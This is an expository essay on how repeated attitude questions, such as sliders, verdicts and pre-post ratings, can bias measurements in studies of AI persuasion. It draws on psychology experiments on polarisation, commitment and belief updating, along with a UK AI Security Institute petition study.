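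One of the experiments also varied how often researchers visited. Households that answered questions every two weeks were much more likely to chlorinate their water than households that answered twice a year. The frequent surveys about diarrhoea also biased the estimated benefit of a programme that improved the water at its source. This is a real example of the interaction described earlier, *R*(1) − *R*(0). It may have arisen because families who were often asked about diarrhoea started treating their own water, which left less for a cleaner source to improve.

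Attention could work similarly in an AI study. An opening question may be the only thing that makes the neutral group think about air fare taxes, while the persuasive group will hear about them from the model anyway. The question would then shrink the measured effect on actions that depend largely on being reminded, such as signing a petition or looking something up.

### Answering again weeks later

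The insurance result also matters for follow-up surveys, because it suggests that one interview can influence people for months. Earlier waves of a survey can change what the same people do or say in later waves, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. *Research participation effects* points out that when a study collects data repeatedly, taking part has time to alter people's behaviour, thoughts and emotions, and that earlier data collection alone can bias conclusions from later data.

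In AI persuasion research, the rating that participants give right after the conversation can make the influence look more durable at a follow-up than it is. In the earlier example, the persuasive group finishes at 60 and the neutral group at 52. Suppose this 8-point gap would shrink to 3 points within a month if participants had given no earlier ratings. If their follow-up answers are 80% their current belief and 20% the answer they remember giving after the conversation, the measured gap will be 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4 points. The researchers will report that half of the effect survived, when only three eighths of it did.

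People may not remember a slider position for a month, in which case this bias would be small. Stating a new opinion could have a longer-lasting effect by making people more likely to keep it. Someone who says during the study that she supports the tax may go on thinking of herself as a supporter. Her belief would then be real, but a person who had the same conversation at home and never stated a view might have returned to their earlier opinion.

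Panel conditioning can also hide a lasting effect. The opening question might prompt people in the neutral group to notice news stories about air fares or raise the subject with friends. After a month, some of them will have come across the arguments the model gave the persuasive group on the first day. The gap between the groups then narrows, and the AI's influence seems to have faded when the neutral group has caught up.

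### A stance followed by a petition

Some evaluations ask participants for their stance before and after the conversation, then give them a chance to act on it by signing a petition or donating. Google DeepMind's manipulation studies also include behavioural tasks. Behaviour is an attractive outcome to measure because it requires people to give something up and is closer to what society worries about. But in the sequence above, participants decide whether to act just after stating their position.

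A person who has just recorded strong support may find it awkward not to sign. Recording opposition may instead make someone less likely to sign than if nobody had asked. Wood and colleagues cite research in which asking questions reduced a behaviour among people with negative attitudes towards it.

Such reactions can bias the comparison even if supporters react the same way in both groups and so do opponents. Suppose that without any ratings, 30% of the persuasive group and 18% of the neutral group would sign, an effect of 12 points. Suppose also that rating the tax makes supporters 5 points more likely to sign and opponents 5 points less likely. The neutral group is evenly split, so the two reactions cancel. In the persuasive group, 70% support the tax, so signing rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points and the measured effect is 14 points. But if the ratings serve mainly as a reminder, they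 might raise signing by 4 points in the neutral group and not at all in the persuasive group, which has just spent several minutes on the subject. The measured effect would then be 8 points.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that used this sequence with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. Participants first rated their support for a real petition, and for the organisation behind it, on seven-point scales. They then talked for about seven minutes on average with a model that either tried to persuade them to sign or discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. Afterwards they rated their support again, and finally they could sign the petition with their name and email address.

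Persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. In the second experiment, participants who had talked with a persuasive model were also 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a small charity payment to the organisation behind the petition.

Reactivity alone can't explain these differences, because both groups answered the same questions at the same points. To account for even the smaller difference, the ratings would have to raise signing by 12.8 points more in one group than in the other. Wood and colleagues' unadjusted average for the whole effect of asking corresponds to about 10 points in the example above, before subtracting any effect on the control group. An interaction of a few points is much more plausible, and the experiments can't rule one out, because everyone who reached the petition had already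 rated it twice.

Two of the study's other results make an interaction more plausible. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition, and they would find it awkward to refuse after answering "strongly agree". One of the persuasion strategies also worked much like a question. The model led participants through increasingly specific commitments, from shared values to an explicit pledge, and this raised signing by 20.6 points. Rating one's support for a petition is a mild version of the first step, and the researchers asked everyone to do it, including the control group. The control group may therefore have received a little of the treatment, as with the pedometers in the walking trial.

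The study's best-known result is that effects on attitudes did not predict effects on behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated both effects for each of 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and for each of eight persuasion strategies in the second. The correlations were 0.05 and 0.18, and neither was statistically significant. These are correlations between conditions, so they don't mean that a person's support for a petition is unrelated to whether that person signs it. They are also imprecise because there were so few conditions. Rough 95% intervals run from −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

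The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of the eight strategies for signing, at 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others reached 23.7 points.

Stating an attitude could still affect behaviour despite the missing correlation. Every condition included the same ratings, so the ratings could have made people more likely to sign in all 15 combinations and all eight strategies without producing a correlation. The missing correlation also doesn't show that reactivity distorted the attitude ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret it as a sign that information may change minds, while other kinds of appeal get people who already agree to act.

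The result weakens one possible remedy for reactivity, which is to infer from people's behaviour the beliefs they understate on the slider. The strategy that changes beliefs most may not be the one that changes signing most, so signing a petition can't serve as a more accurate measure of belief than the slider. To learn how much the ratings themselves contribute to signing, researchers would have to send a randomly chosen part of each group straight from the conversation to the petition.

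## Repeated answers can make attitudes more extreme

Psychologists have disagreed about whether repeating an opinion makes it more extreme. In a study that timed people's answers, Powell and Fazio reported that repetition did not move the answers further from the midpoint of the scale. Downing and colleagues suspected that the effect was real and that the test had missed it.

Downing and colleagues objected that Powell and Fazio had compared each person's own answers when measuring speed, but had compared different people when measuring extremity. People vary so much in how strongly they feel about any issue that a small effect on extremity would be hard to detect this way. Downing and colleagues also blamed the numbered scales. Someone who has circled 3 on a nine-point scale several times probably remembers roughly where the circle went, and can mark the same place again even while feeling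 more strongly than before.

### Repetition with and without numbers

Downing and colleagues tested the memory explanation by comparing two answer formats in the same experiment that timed students' answers. Students first answered about each issue zero, one, three or five times, either on nine-point scales or by choosing between two words, such as "good" and "bad". Everyone then rated the issues on a 29-point scale from "oppose" to "support". Among students who had chosen between words, the final ratings were more extreme on issues they had answered about more often (p = .02). Among students who had used the nine-point scales, there was no trend. But the direct test of whether the two formats differed gave p = .08, so the difference could be due to chance.

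Because the choices were forced, a student with no view on offshore drilling had to pick a side, and may have stuck to it even when the 29-point scale later allowed a neutral answer. Downing and colleagues therefore ran a second study in which 61 students answered aloud in their own words. Each issue appeared on a screen for nine seconds, and the instructions said that it was fine not to feel much either way. The students then used the same 29-point scale, which runs 14 points either side of its midpoint. The last column of the table converts their ratings to a 0–100 slider.

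| Earlier spoken answers | Average distance from midpoint (out of 14) | Same distance on a 0–100 slider (out of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.98 | 28.5 |
| 1 | 7.78 | 27.8 |
| 3 | 8.20 | 29.3 |
| 5 | 9.08 | 32.4 |

The upward trend was significant (p = .015), but most of it came from the issues with five earlier answers. After one earlier answer, ratings were slightly less extreme than after none. If slider ratings behaved the same way, the single opening question in a pre-post study would have almost no effect on later ratings, while five earlier answers in a turn-by-turn study would make ratings about 4 points more extreme. Downing and colleagues suspected that the effect would fade with time but made no claim about how long it lasts.

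Their evidence on attitudes comes from only 75 students who made forced choices and 61 who gave spoken answers. Other experiments found no such effect. In 1986 Fazio and colleagues used forced choices and found no consistent change in extremity, though they had only 18 participants and compared nine with nine on each topic. Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact*, reports another null result from 1992 and describes Fazio's later argument that repetition polarises only people who start out neutral, because the questions make them take a side. The results from the students who gave spoken answers are evidence against this, because those students were free to stay neutral, though some may still have felt they ought to have an opinion. Norris also points out that people near the end of a scale have little room to become more extreme, so a real effect on them would be hard to detect.

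### A stronger view or a different use of the scale

Repetition may work like practice. Each time a student calls offshore drilling "bad", they may associate the word more strongly with the topic and drop more of their qualifications. They would then choose a position near one end when given a scale with many positions. The students' spoken answers did become slightly more extreme and less detailed with repetition, although neither trend quite reached statistical significance.

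If this account is right, repetition should also polarise judgments unrelated to attitudes. In a third study, Downing and colleagues showed 55 students 27 Chinese characters in shades running from red through purple to blue. The students described the colour of each character three, five or eight times, either by choosing between two words or by using their own. They then saw the characters in black and rated from memory how red or blue each had been. With both methods, they remembered the colours they had described most often as closer to pure red or pure blue.

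Downing and colleagues also considered a link with accessibility, since people may judge a view to be strong because it comes to mind quickly. The students whose answers sped up most with repetition tended to polarise most. But repetition's effect on extremity was no longer significant after adjusting for speed, and neither was its effect on speed after adjusting for extremity, so the data don't show that one causes the other.

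Norris repeated the colour experiment with 611 people. On a measure running from 0 at the midpoint to 4 at either end, the average rating rose from 2.37 for characters judged three times to 2.54 for those judged eight times, equivalent to about 2 points on a 0–100 slider. The true average was 2.22, so repetition took people further from the right answer, which better memory is unlikely to explain.

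People also became more confident with repetition, and Norris suspected that some were using the ends of the scale to show how sure they were rather than how blue the character had been. In a second experiment with 293 people, half used a numbered scale and half picked from a row of the actual shades. As the number of judgments rose from three to eight, average extremity rose from 2.53 to 2.65 on the numbered scale. On the row of shades, it went from 2.66 to 2.62, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People using the shades still picked more extreme ones than they had seen, and Norris concluded that misreading the scale and changes in judgment may both contribute.

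Answers on a slider running from complete disagreement to complete agreement can be misread in the same way. After several questions, Ruth might move the slider from 40 to 35 because she is surer that she mildly opposes the tax, not because she opposes it more. Her answer would have changed even though her belief had not. Better labels on the slider might prevent this.

### Sliders and yes-or-no questions

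Answering repeatedly on a 0–100 slider may polarise attitudes less than answering a series of agree-or-disagree questions. Ruth can remember answering "about 40" and give the same answer again, but if she has only said "disagree", she still has to work out how strongly she disagrees. The evidence for this is a marginal difference between formats in the first study by Downing and colleagues, which used nine-point scales rather than sliders.

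The remembered number that stops Ruth's answer from drifting down to 35 can also stop it from rising to 55 after the model has persuaded her. This is the opinion anchor that McDonald and Hanmer describe. A slider may therefore reduce one bias by strengthening another.

The riskiest design is probably a series of forced choices followed by a scale, such as asking participants in an AI study whether they agree or disagree after every message and then giving them a slider at the end. When every question is yes-or-no, as in Havin and Kleinman's study, the answers can't become more extreme, but people whose views have hardened may be less willing to switch.

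### Thinking, explaining and related questions

A rating takes a few seconds, but AI studies often ask for more. Hackenburg and colleagues had participants explain their view in writing before the conversation, which gives them time to think about it. The psychologist Abraham Tesser and others found that people's attitudes towards something also end up more extreme when they have time to think about it than when researchers distract them. Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and number of cognitions as determinants of attitude change*, tested the idea that people use the time to come up with more thoughts that fit the view they already hold. Valenti and Tesser (1981), in *On the mechanism of thought-induced attitude change*, allowed only 90 seconds, roughly the time it takes to type a few sentences defending an opinion.

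*A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (Tormala, Leone and Clarkson, 2011) reports that psychologists have repeatedly shown that thinking about a topic can make attitudes more extreme. Analysing one's reasons may have a different effect, however. *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification* (Min, 2005) found that thinking about a topic made attitudes slightly more extreme, while analysing the reasons for them made them slightly less so. It is therefore hard to predict whether writing an explanation would make the attitudes of participants in an AI study more or less extreme.

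Questions about one issue can also affect answers about another. Judd, Drake and colleagues (1991), in *Some Dynamic Properties of Attitude Structures*, asked 59 students about capital punishment and handgun control, in random order. Ratings of the second issue were more extreme, averaging about 1.9 out of a possible 3, compared with about 1.5 for the first. Before rating the second issue, the students had also guessed what six imaginary people would think about the first, so they had done more than answer a single question.

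A further experiment with 105 students compared related and unrelated pairs of issues. Extremity rose from 1.55 to 1.88 when the second issue was related to the first, and fell slightly, from 1.60 to 1.51, when it was not. The difference between the pairs was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, but the evidence for it was stronger after adjusting for how favourable the ratings were. An AI study that asks for agreement with several statements about the same policy might get more extreme answers to the later ones, even if it asks about each just once. Fatigue may counteract this, since Judd and colleagues note that answers late in a long survey tend to be less extreme.

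### Conversation as repeated expression

Participants in an AI conversation also state their views in the messages they type. The nearest parallel in this research is group discussion. People who discuss an opinion with others who share it usually end up holding a more extreme version. This happened after 15-minute discussions of American presidents and candidates in *Partisan underestimation of the polarizing influence of group discussion*. But people in a discussion both hear and make arguments, and the usual explanations for the shift concern what they hear.

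Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, separated the effect of stating a view from the effect of hearing others discuss the issue. They formed 35 groups of four students who agreed on five issues. The students met in changing pairs for a minute at a time, each speaking for 30 seconds on an assigned issue while the other listened. A fixed schedule made how often a student spoke about an issue almost unrelated to how often they heard about it. Each extra time students stated their view, their final rating moved 0.09 points further from the midpoint of a 29-point scale. This equals about a third of a point on a 0–100 slider, or 2 points for someone who spoke six times. Hearing about an issue more often had no reliable effect, although hearing about it from more people probably did.

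Speaking had a larger effect in groups whose members reused one another's arguments. Brauer and colleagues tested this in a second experiment, in which 44 groups of three held freer discussions. They secretly instructed one member of each group either to reuse the others' arguments or to avoid doing so. Each statement of a view added 0.44 points of extremity in the groups with reuse and 0.14 points in the others. This difference was marginal (p < .10) and reached the usual threshold for significance only after the researchers excluded one group that had almost nothing to say.

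Chatbots often acknowledge a user's point before answering it. When Ruth objects that the tax would hurt families with relatives abroad, the model may restate her objection, which could strengthen her view just before the model tries to change it. Brauer and colleagues favour the explanation that people feel validated when someone else uses their argument. People may care less about validation from a machine, and the members of every group in these experiments broadly agreed with each other, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to a model arguing the other side.

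People who talk to chatbots at home also type out what they think, so any polarisation that comes from typing replies is part of the influence researchers want to measure. It becomes a measurement error when a study requires more replies than people would otherwise write, or makes them defend their position beforehand. Ruth may already state her view in each of her four replies, so a slider after every message might add less polarisation than the laboratory experiments suggest.

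### Which way the error runs

Polarisation moves answers away from the midpoint, so the error it causes depends on which side the AI takes. If people start at 40, as Ruth did, and answering repeatedly moves them 3 points further from the midpoint, those in the neutral group finish at 37. The table shows what a study would record for three hypothetical AI models, where movement in the direction the AI argues is positive.

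| What the AI does | True effect | Before-after change | Difference from neutral group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the tax and moves people from 40 to 48 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Argues against the tax and moves people from 40 to 32 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Argues for the tax and quickly moves people from 40 to 60 | 20 | 23 | 26 |

In the first row, people still oppose the tax at the end, and repetition moves them from 48 back to 45. In the second, it moves them from 32 to 29. The before-after change therefore understates the influence of an AI that opposes people's first view and overstates the influence of one that reinforces it. This is a particular problem for the measures of "belief strengthening" that some AI evaluations report, because they include polarisation caused by repeated answers. Subtracting the neutral group's change removes the error in both rows, provided that group answers equally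 often.

The third row shows how the correction can fail. Once the AI has won people over, they spend the rest of the conversation telling the researchers they support the tax. Repetition now pushes them up to 63 and the neutral group down to 37, so the study overstates the influence of an AI that opposed their first view. This case is speculative. In the first study by Downing and colleagues, 94% of answers fell on the side the student usually took on that issue, so hardly anyone was practising a new position.

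When an AI argues for the same side with everyone, polarisation has less effect on the average change in attitudes. Opponents become more opposed and supporters more supportive, and in an evenly split sample the two shifts roughly cancel. Before-after changes would still make the AI look better at encouraging supporters than at winning over opponents. The shifts can't cancel when the AI always argues against the participant's first answer, as it did in the experiment by Moore and colleagues, because polarisation then lowers the AI's measured influence for every participant it fails to win over.

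Regression to the mean has the opposite effect in that design. In the earlier example, it made the AI look 4 points more persuasive, which is about as large as the polarisation after five spoken answers. A neutral control group subject to both could show no average change, so the lack of change isn't good evidence that the questions had no effect.

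## Answering along the way can slow a change of mind

An answer may become harder to shift even if it stays at the same point on the scale. This matters most for turn-by-turn elicitation, because Ruth restates her position while the model is still trying to change it.

Ruth might stick to what she has said out of commitment, since people tend to adjust their views to suit a decision they have made. *The cost of asking* (White, Pothos and Jarrett, 2020) describes an experiment by Sharot and colleagues in which a blind choice between two options influenced how much people liked them afterwards, but not when a computer chose for them. The paper also cites Holyoak and Simon, who gave people a complex legal case and found that they re-evaluated the arguments to fit their verdict. Ruth might similarly find reasons to doubt the model's emissions figures once she has said she opposes the tax.

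She may also hold back her answers, even when the model has convinced her, because she wants to look consistent.

### Certainty after repetition

Repeating an attitude can also make people surer of it. Holland, Verplanken and van Knippenberg (2003), in *From repetition to conviction*, had some people express their attitudes repeatedly and others only once. Those who repeated themselves felt more certain and thought they were less likely to change their minds, but they did not consider the attitudes more important or more central to their values. Their attitudes also came to mind more easily, and the analysis suggested that people take this ease as a sign of commitment. Ruth may feel that she has a settled view of the tax because the number 40 comes to mind at once, even though it does so only because she gave it two minutes ago.

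People's forecasts of whether they will change their minds may be wrong, so a test has to present them with an opposing argument. *Unpacking attitude certainty* (Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker, 2007) reports such a test. It divides certainty into clarity, the sense of knowing what one's attitude is, and correctness, the sense that the attitude is right. Expressing an attitude repeatedly raised clarity, while feedback about how many other people agreed affected correctness. In the last experiment, people with more clarity or more correctness were more resistant to a message against their attitude. Answering on a slider after every message could make Ruth clearer about where she stands on the tax, even though it gives her no evidence that she is right. On these results, the added clarity would be enough to make her harder to persuade.

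People who are torn are an exception. Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008) argue in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already has. In their experiments, certainty made people with one-sided attitudes more resistant to persuasion but people with mixed feelings less resistant. A rating near the middle of a slider could come from someone who barely cares or from someone with strong feelings on both sides, and repeated questions might make the second person easier to persuade.

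### Twelve clues about a murder suspect

The closest experiment to turn-by-turn elicitation did not involve AI. In *Zeno's paradox in decision making*, Yearsley and Pothos (2016) recruited 450 people online and told them about a hypothetical murder suspect, Smith, whose flatmate, Dixon, had died from an overdose of sleeping pills. The prosecution claimed that Smith had slipped the pills into Dixon's drink, and the defence claimed that Dixon had taken them deliberately. Participants said whether they thought Smith was guilty or innocent and briefly explained why. About 95% chose innocent, and the analysis covers only them.

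Participants then read 12 pieces of evidence against Smith, such as a previous conviction for assault. Each piece was weak by design, but together they made a fairly strong case. Yearsley and Pothos warned participants that they would see nothing from the defence. One group gave a second verdict only after reading all 12 pieces. The other five groups also gave verdicts along the way, after every one, two, three, four or six pieces. Participants had to write a reason for each verdict, and a screen then reminded them of their answer. *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating* (2016), a shorter paper by Yearsley and Pothos on the same experiment, reports that they analysed 425 people after exclusions.

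They measured the share of people who answered "innocent" every time. If answering had no effect on opinion, this share should fall as people give more verdicts, because each one is another chance to say "guilty", if only by mistake. Instead, it generally rose with the number of intermediate verdicts, though it dipped at the highest numbers. This measure makes a slowing effect harder to detect, because people who said "guilty" once and then went back to "innocent" counted as having changed their minds, and only those who answered often had much opportunity to do this.

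Yearsley and Pothos repeated the experiment with 581 people from another recruitment website and found a less simple pattern. A single intermediate verdict lowered the share of people who never changed their verdict, and the share rose only when people gave verdicts more often. They propose that people usually pay less attention to each successive clue, and that stopping to give a verdict renews their attention. One interruption could then make the later clues more persuasive, while many could make people more likely to keep their first verdict.

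In both experiments, the group that answered after every clue was the smallest in the analysis, with 64 people in the first (the other groups averaged about 72) and 73 in the second (the others averaged about 89). Chance could explain this. But if the extra questions led more people to quit or write careless reasons, the people who remained may have differed from those in the other groups.

Everyone also gave a verdict before seeing any evidence, so the experiment can't show what effect that opening verdict had. It compares something like a pre-post design with something like turn-by-turn elicitation. For AI studies, it bears on the added effect of asking people questions during a conversation when they have already been asked one beforehand.

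### How frequent answers could freeze an opinion

Yearsley and Pothos predicted the slowdown with a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory, though they do not claim that the brain is a quantum system. In theory, continuously measuring an unstable particle can stop it from decaying, which physicists call the quantum Zeno effect.

The model represents a person's opinion as an arrow. The arrow points straight up, at zero degrees, when the person is sure that Smith is innocent, and sideways, at 90 degrees, when the person is sure that he is guilty. Each clue turns the arrow a little further toward guilt. When a researcher asks for a verdict, the person answers "innocent" with a probability equal to the squared cosine of the arrow's angle. Answering resets the arrow, so someone who has just said "innocent" is back at zero degrees, and the next clue turns the arrow from there.

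Let *γ* be the total angle through which the evidence would turn the arrow if nobody asked along the way, and let *N* be the number of verdicts after the opening one, including the last. With equally strong clues and evenly spaced verdicts, the arrow turns by *γ*/*N* before each verdict. The chance of answering "innocent" every time is cos²(*γ*/*N*) multiplied by itself *N* times:

chance of no reversal = cos²ᴺ(*γ*/*N*)

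Suppose *γ* is 60 degrees. With one verdict at the end, the chance of no reversal is cos² 60°, or 25%. With two verdicts, the arrow turns 30 degrees before each. The chance of answering "innocent" is 75% each time, so the chance of no reversal is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. With four, the arrow turns 15 degrees before each, so the chance of answering "innocent" is 93% each time and the chance of no reversal is 76%.

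The first opinion persists because halving a small turn cuts the chance of changing the verdict by more than half. A 30-degree turn has a 25% chance of changing it, but a 15-degree turn has only a 7% chance. Once the turns are small, splitting the same total turn among twice as many verdicts therefore roughly halves the overall chance of a change. If verdicts were endlessly frequent, the opinion would never change.

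People sometimes give an answer that doesn't match what they think. Yearsley and Pothos allowed for this in their full model and estimated the error rate at about 3% per answer in the first experiment. The table applies that rate to the 60-degree example, leaving out the rare cases in which a mistake hides a real change of mind. In the last column, answering has no effect on opinion and only the mistakes accumulate.

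| Verdicts after the opening one | Chance of no reversal, by the formula | With 3% mistakes | With 3% mistakes, if answering has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 56% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 | 69% | 63% | 23% |
| 4 | 76% | 67% | 22% |
| 6 | 83% | 69% | 21% |
| 12 | 91% | 63% | 17% |

These percentages illustrate the model and are not experimental results. In the experiment, the evidence was weaker and the chance of a guilty verdict never rose above 50%. But the third column has the same general shape as the first experiment's results, including the dip. With 12 verdicts, about 31% of people who believed Smith innocent throughout would say "guilty" at least once by mistake, so such mistakes could produce the dip even if frequent answering still made people less likely to abandon their first verdict.

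### Explanations that need no quantum theory

The quantum model fitted the results far better than a model in which answering has no effect. For the first experiment, Yearsley and Pothos calculated that the results were about 340,000 times more probable under the quantum model (the Bayes factor). This is mainly evidence against the no-effect model, because any theory in which people stick to their earlier answers would probably also have fitted better. Yearsley and Pothos also dropped one of the six data points as an outlier when they set the parameters for both models, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

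The simplest alternative is that people remember their last verdict and want to appear consistent. Yearsley and Pothos accept that this explanation could fit their data, but argue it would need two features to match the quantum predictions. First, the memory of a verdict would have to cancel the evidence that came before it. Someone who said "innocent" halfway through would be no more likely to change their mind over the last six clues than over the first six. If the memory only counted as one more clue in Smith's favour, the predictions would differ. Second, opinions close to certainty would have to be especially hard to move.

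Those are requirements for reproducing the quantum model exactly, but explaining the data may not require that much precision. With about 70 people in each group, each share is uncertain by up to 12 percentage points either way. A looser theory in which people tend to repeat their earlier answers might fit the data well enough.

The written reasons are another possible cause. Someone who has typed "nobody saw him touch the glass" has an argument ready when the next clue arrives. Repeating a verdict was also less work, which may have mattered to participants earning 50 cents for about ten minutes. Those who had already defended "innocent" several times could reuse an old reason, but "guilty" required a new one. Being asked after each clue may also have led people to consider whether that clue alone was enough to convict Smith, and no single clue was.

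People who had to give and defend frequent verdicts generally changed their minds less often, whichever explanation is right. The explanation matters for predicting what happens when participants aren't asked for reasons or given reminders. If writing a defence is the main cause, asking only for a slider rating after each message may do little harm, while asking participants to explain their view before the AI has argued with it may do more.

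*Quantum Zeno effect in decision-making* (Perini, Gronchi and colleagues, 2023) tested the role of memory with 3,241 people. Participants received three pairs of clues about a hypothetical person and gave a judgment after each pair. Some gave all three judgments in one sitting, and others waited 30 minutes between them. The researchers also varied whether participants could see their earlier answers. People became less consistent only when they had both waited and been unable to see those answers.

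Memory could explain this pattern, because people can repeat an answer that is on the screen or still fresh in their minds. The pattern also suggests that hiding Ruth's previous slider position would not stop it from influencing her answers during a ten-minute conversation. However, every participant gave all three judgments, so the experiment compares conditions that make an earlier answer easier or harder to remember. It can't show how people would have judged if they hadn't been asked along the way.

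People may not have to answer aloud for their change of mind to slow. *The dynamical quantum Zeno effect in quantum decision theory* (Rossi, 2020) uses a variant of the quantum model to predict that silent evaluation would be enough. In its thought experiment, people reading about Smith privately consider whether they are willing to report him or spend time with him. No data yet support this prediction. If it is correct, people who weigh an AI's arguments while chatting with it at home also slow their own change of mind, and a study's questions would add less distortion than the Smith experiments imply.

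### From verdicts to a slider

AI studies usually ask for a number, which lets people report a gradual change of mind. In the earlier example, four messages would move Ruth's belief from 40 to 60. On a slider, she can report this in small steps, and no answer flatly contradicts the one before. If she can only agree or disagree, she can change her answer only by reversing it. She may wait until she feels sure, and if that takes a belief of 65, the study will record no change. The slowdown might therefore be much smaller on a slider than it was with verdicts about Smith, although a slider also gives Ruth an exact number to stay close to.

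There is good evidence that giving one rating can affect the next, but it doesn't always keep the second close to the first. White and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people saw pairs of items, such as smartphone advertisements or celebrities' faces, one positive and one negative. They always rated the second item and sometimes rated the first. People gave an unappealing advertisement a lower score when they had already rated an appealing one than when they had only looked at the appealing one. Likewise, rating a negative item first raised the score of a positive one. White and colleagues then found the same kind of contrast in workplace opinion surveys, across four experiments with 868 people from 84 organisations.

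Here the earlier rating moved people further in the direction of the new item, whereas earlier verdicts about Smith made them move less. One difference is that the adverts and faces were unrelated, so participants had no previous answer to be consistent with and could use the first rating only as a standard of comparison. An AI study might produce both effects. Repeatedly rating the air fare tax could keep Ruth close to her first answer, while rating how convincing she finds each message could make a weak message seem worse after a strong one.

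Researchers who study televised political debates sometimes collect responses even more often, by having viewers turn a dial throughout the broadcast to show their reactions. The readings move, although the idealised formula, taken literally, implies that people who answer continuously never change their answer. That movement is only weak evidence against a slowdown, because viewers typically react to what a speaker is saying at that moment rather than restating a position, and they don't have to defend each turn of the dial.

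Researchers also can't tell from the readings whether using the dial changed what viewers thought of the debate. To find out, they would need to compare these viewers' later opinions with those of people who watched without a dial.

### Less weight on what follows a choice

Some of the slowdown may not come from wanting to look consistent. It also appears in tasks with numbers and moving dots, where people have no opinion to defend and little reason to care how they come across. In *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information*, Bronfman and colleagues (2015) found that making a choice partway through a stream of evidence made people less sensitive to the rest of it.

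In one experiment, participants watched 16 numbers between 10 and 90 appear one after another and then estimated the average. Halfway through, they either judged whether the first eight numbers averaged more or less than 50, or just pressed the space bar. After a judgment, the later numbers influenced the final estimate less than they did after a space bar press, and the estimate was less accurate. Participants had to stop and press a key in both cases, so only the judgment differed.

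For example, suppose the first eight numbers average 54 and the last eight average 40, so the correct answer is 47. Someone who gives 60% of the weight to the first half and 40% to the second will answer 48.4, which is closer to the average they had seen when they made the choice. The weights are invented, but the example shows that an early choice can affect a later answer on a continuous scale, which the results with verdicts about Smith could not establish.

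The loss of sensitivity depends on whether the later evidence supports the earlier choice. In *Confirmation bias through selective overweighting of choice-consistent evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2018), 10 people watched two clouds of moving dots, one after the other. After the first cloud, they chose whether the dots were moving clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line. After the second, they estimated the average direction of both clouds. The second cloud influenced the estimate more when it agreed with the participant's choice than when it contradicted it. Talluri and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the number task, which had 21 participants.

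Participants sometimes chose the wrong direction for the first cloud, so Talluri and colleagues could test whether people then gave more weight to dots that matched their choice or to dots that matched what the first cloud had shown. The choice explained the uneven weighting better.

A later paper, *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2021), compared trials with a choice and trials with a plain button press in both tasks. Making a choice reversed the balance between early and late evidence, so that early evidence mattered more. This paper and the group's earlier one use data from the same 31 or so people, including those from Bronfman and colleagues' number task, so they are less independent than they look. But each person completed many trials, so the estimates are more precise than one would expect from such small samples.

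If political arguments work the same way, an agree-or-disagree question early in a conversation would reduce the influence of an AI that argues against the participant's answer, because all its messages conflict with that answer. An AI that argues for the participant's side would lose less influence or might even gain some. Subtracting the change in a neutral group would not correct this, just as it would not correct for the wish to look consistent. But in the tasks with dots and numbers, the evidence arrives within seconds and the questions have correct answers. A person can also disregard a number without finding a flaw in it, while Ruth may find a good argument about air fares harder to ignore.

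The midway question in these tasks was always a choice between two options. An early slider rating is less certain to have the same effect. If Ruth sets the slider at 40, her answer falls on the "disagree" side, but she may mean "not sure yet", which commits her to very little.

### When the latest message counts most

Other research suggests instead that answering step by step can make people follow the latest argument too closely. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out this idea in their 1992 belief-adjustment model. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that people who give a probability after each piece of information anchor on their current position and adjust it according to how strongly the new information confirms or contradicts it. People who answer only at the end combine all the evidence first and adjust once.

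The updating rule is

*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ × [*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*]

where *S*ₖ is the strength of the belief after the *k*th piece of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *s*(*x*ₖ) is how strongly that piece seems to support or oppose the belief. *R* is a reference point, which is zero when people judge each piece simply as being for or against. The weight *w*ₖ depends on the current belief. Evidence against has a weight proportional to *S*ₖ₋₁, and evidence in favour has a weight proportional to 1 − *S*ₖ₋₁. As Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) put it in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, the stronger a belief is, the more it loses to negative information and the less it gains from positive information.

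Suppose Ruth starts at 50 on the slider and answers after each of two arguments, one for the tax and one against, both with a strength of 0.4. For simplicity, let the weight of an opposing argument equal her current rating, and the weight of a supporting one equal the distance left to 100. If the supporting argument comes first, she rises by 0.4 × 50 to 70 and then falls by 0.4 × 70 to 42. If the opposing argument comes first, she falls by 0.4 × 50 to 30 and then rises by 0.4 × 70 to 58. The order alone makes a difference of 16 points. If she answers only at the end and the two arguments cancel out, she stays at 50 in either order.

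Psychologists call this extra influence of the latest item a recency effect. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports significant recency effects when the evidence was mixed, and larger ones when the pieces were further apart in value. The second result matches the arithmetic in Ruth's example, where halving the strength of both arguments shrinks the difference from 16 points to 4. The effects persisted even after participants received training for the task.

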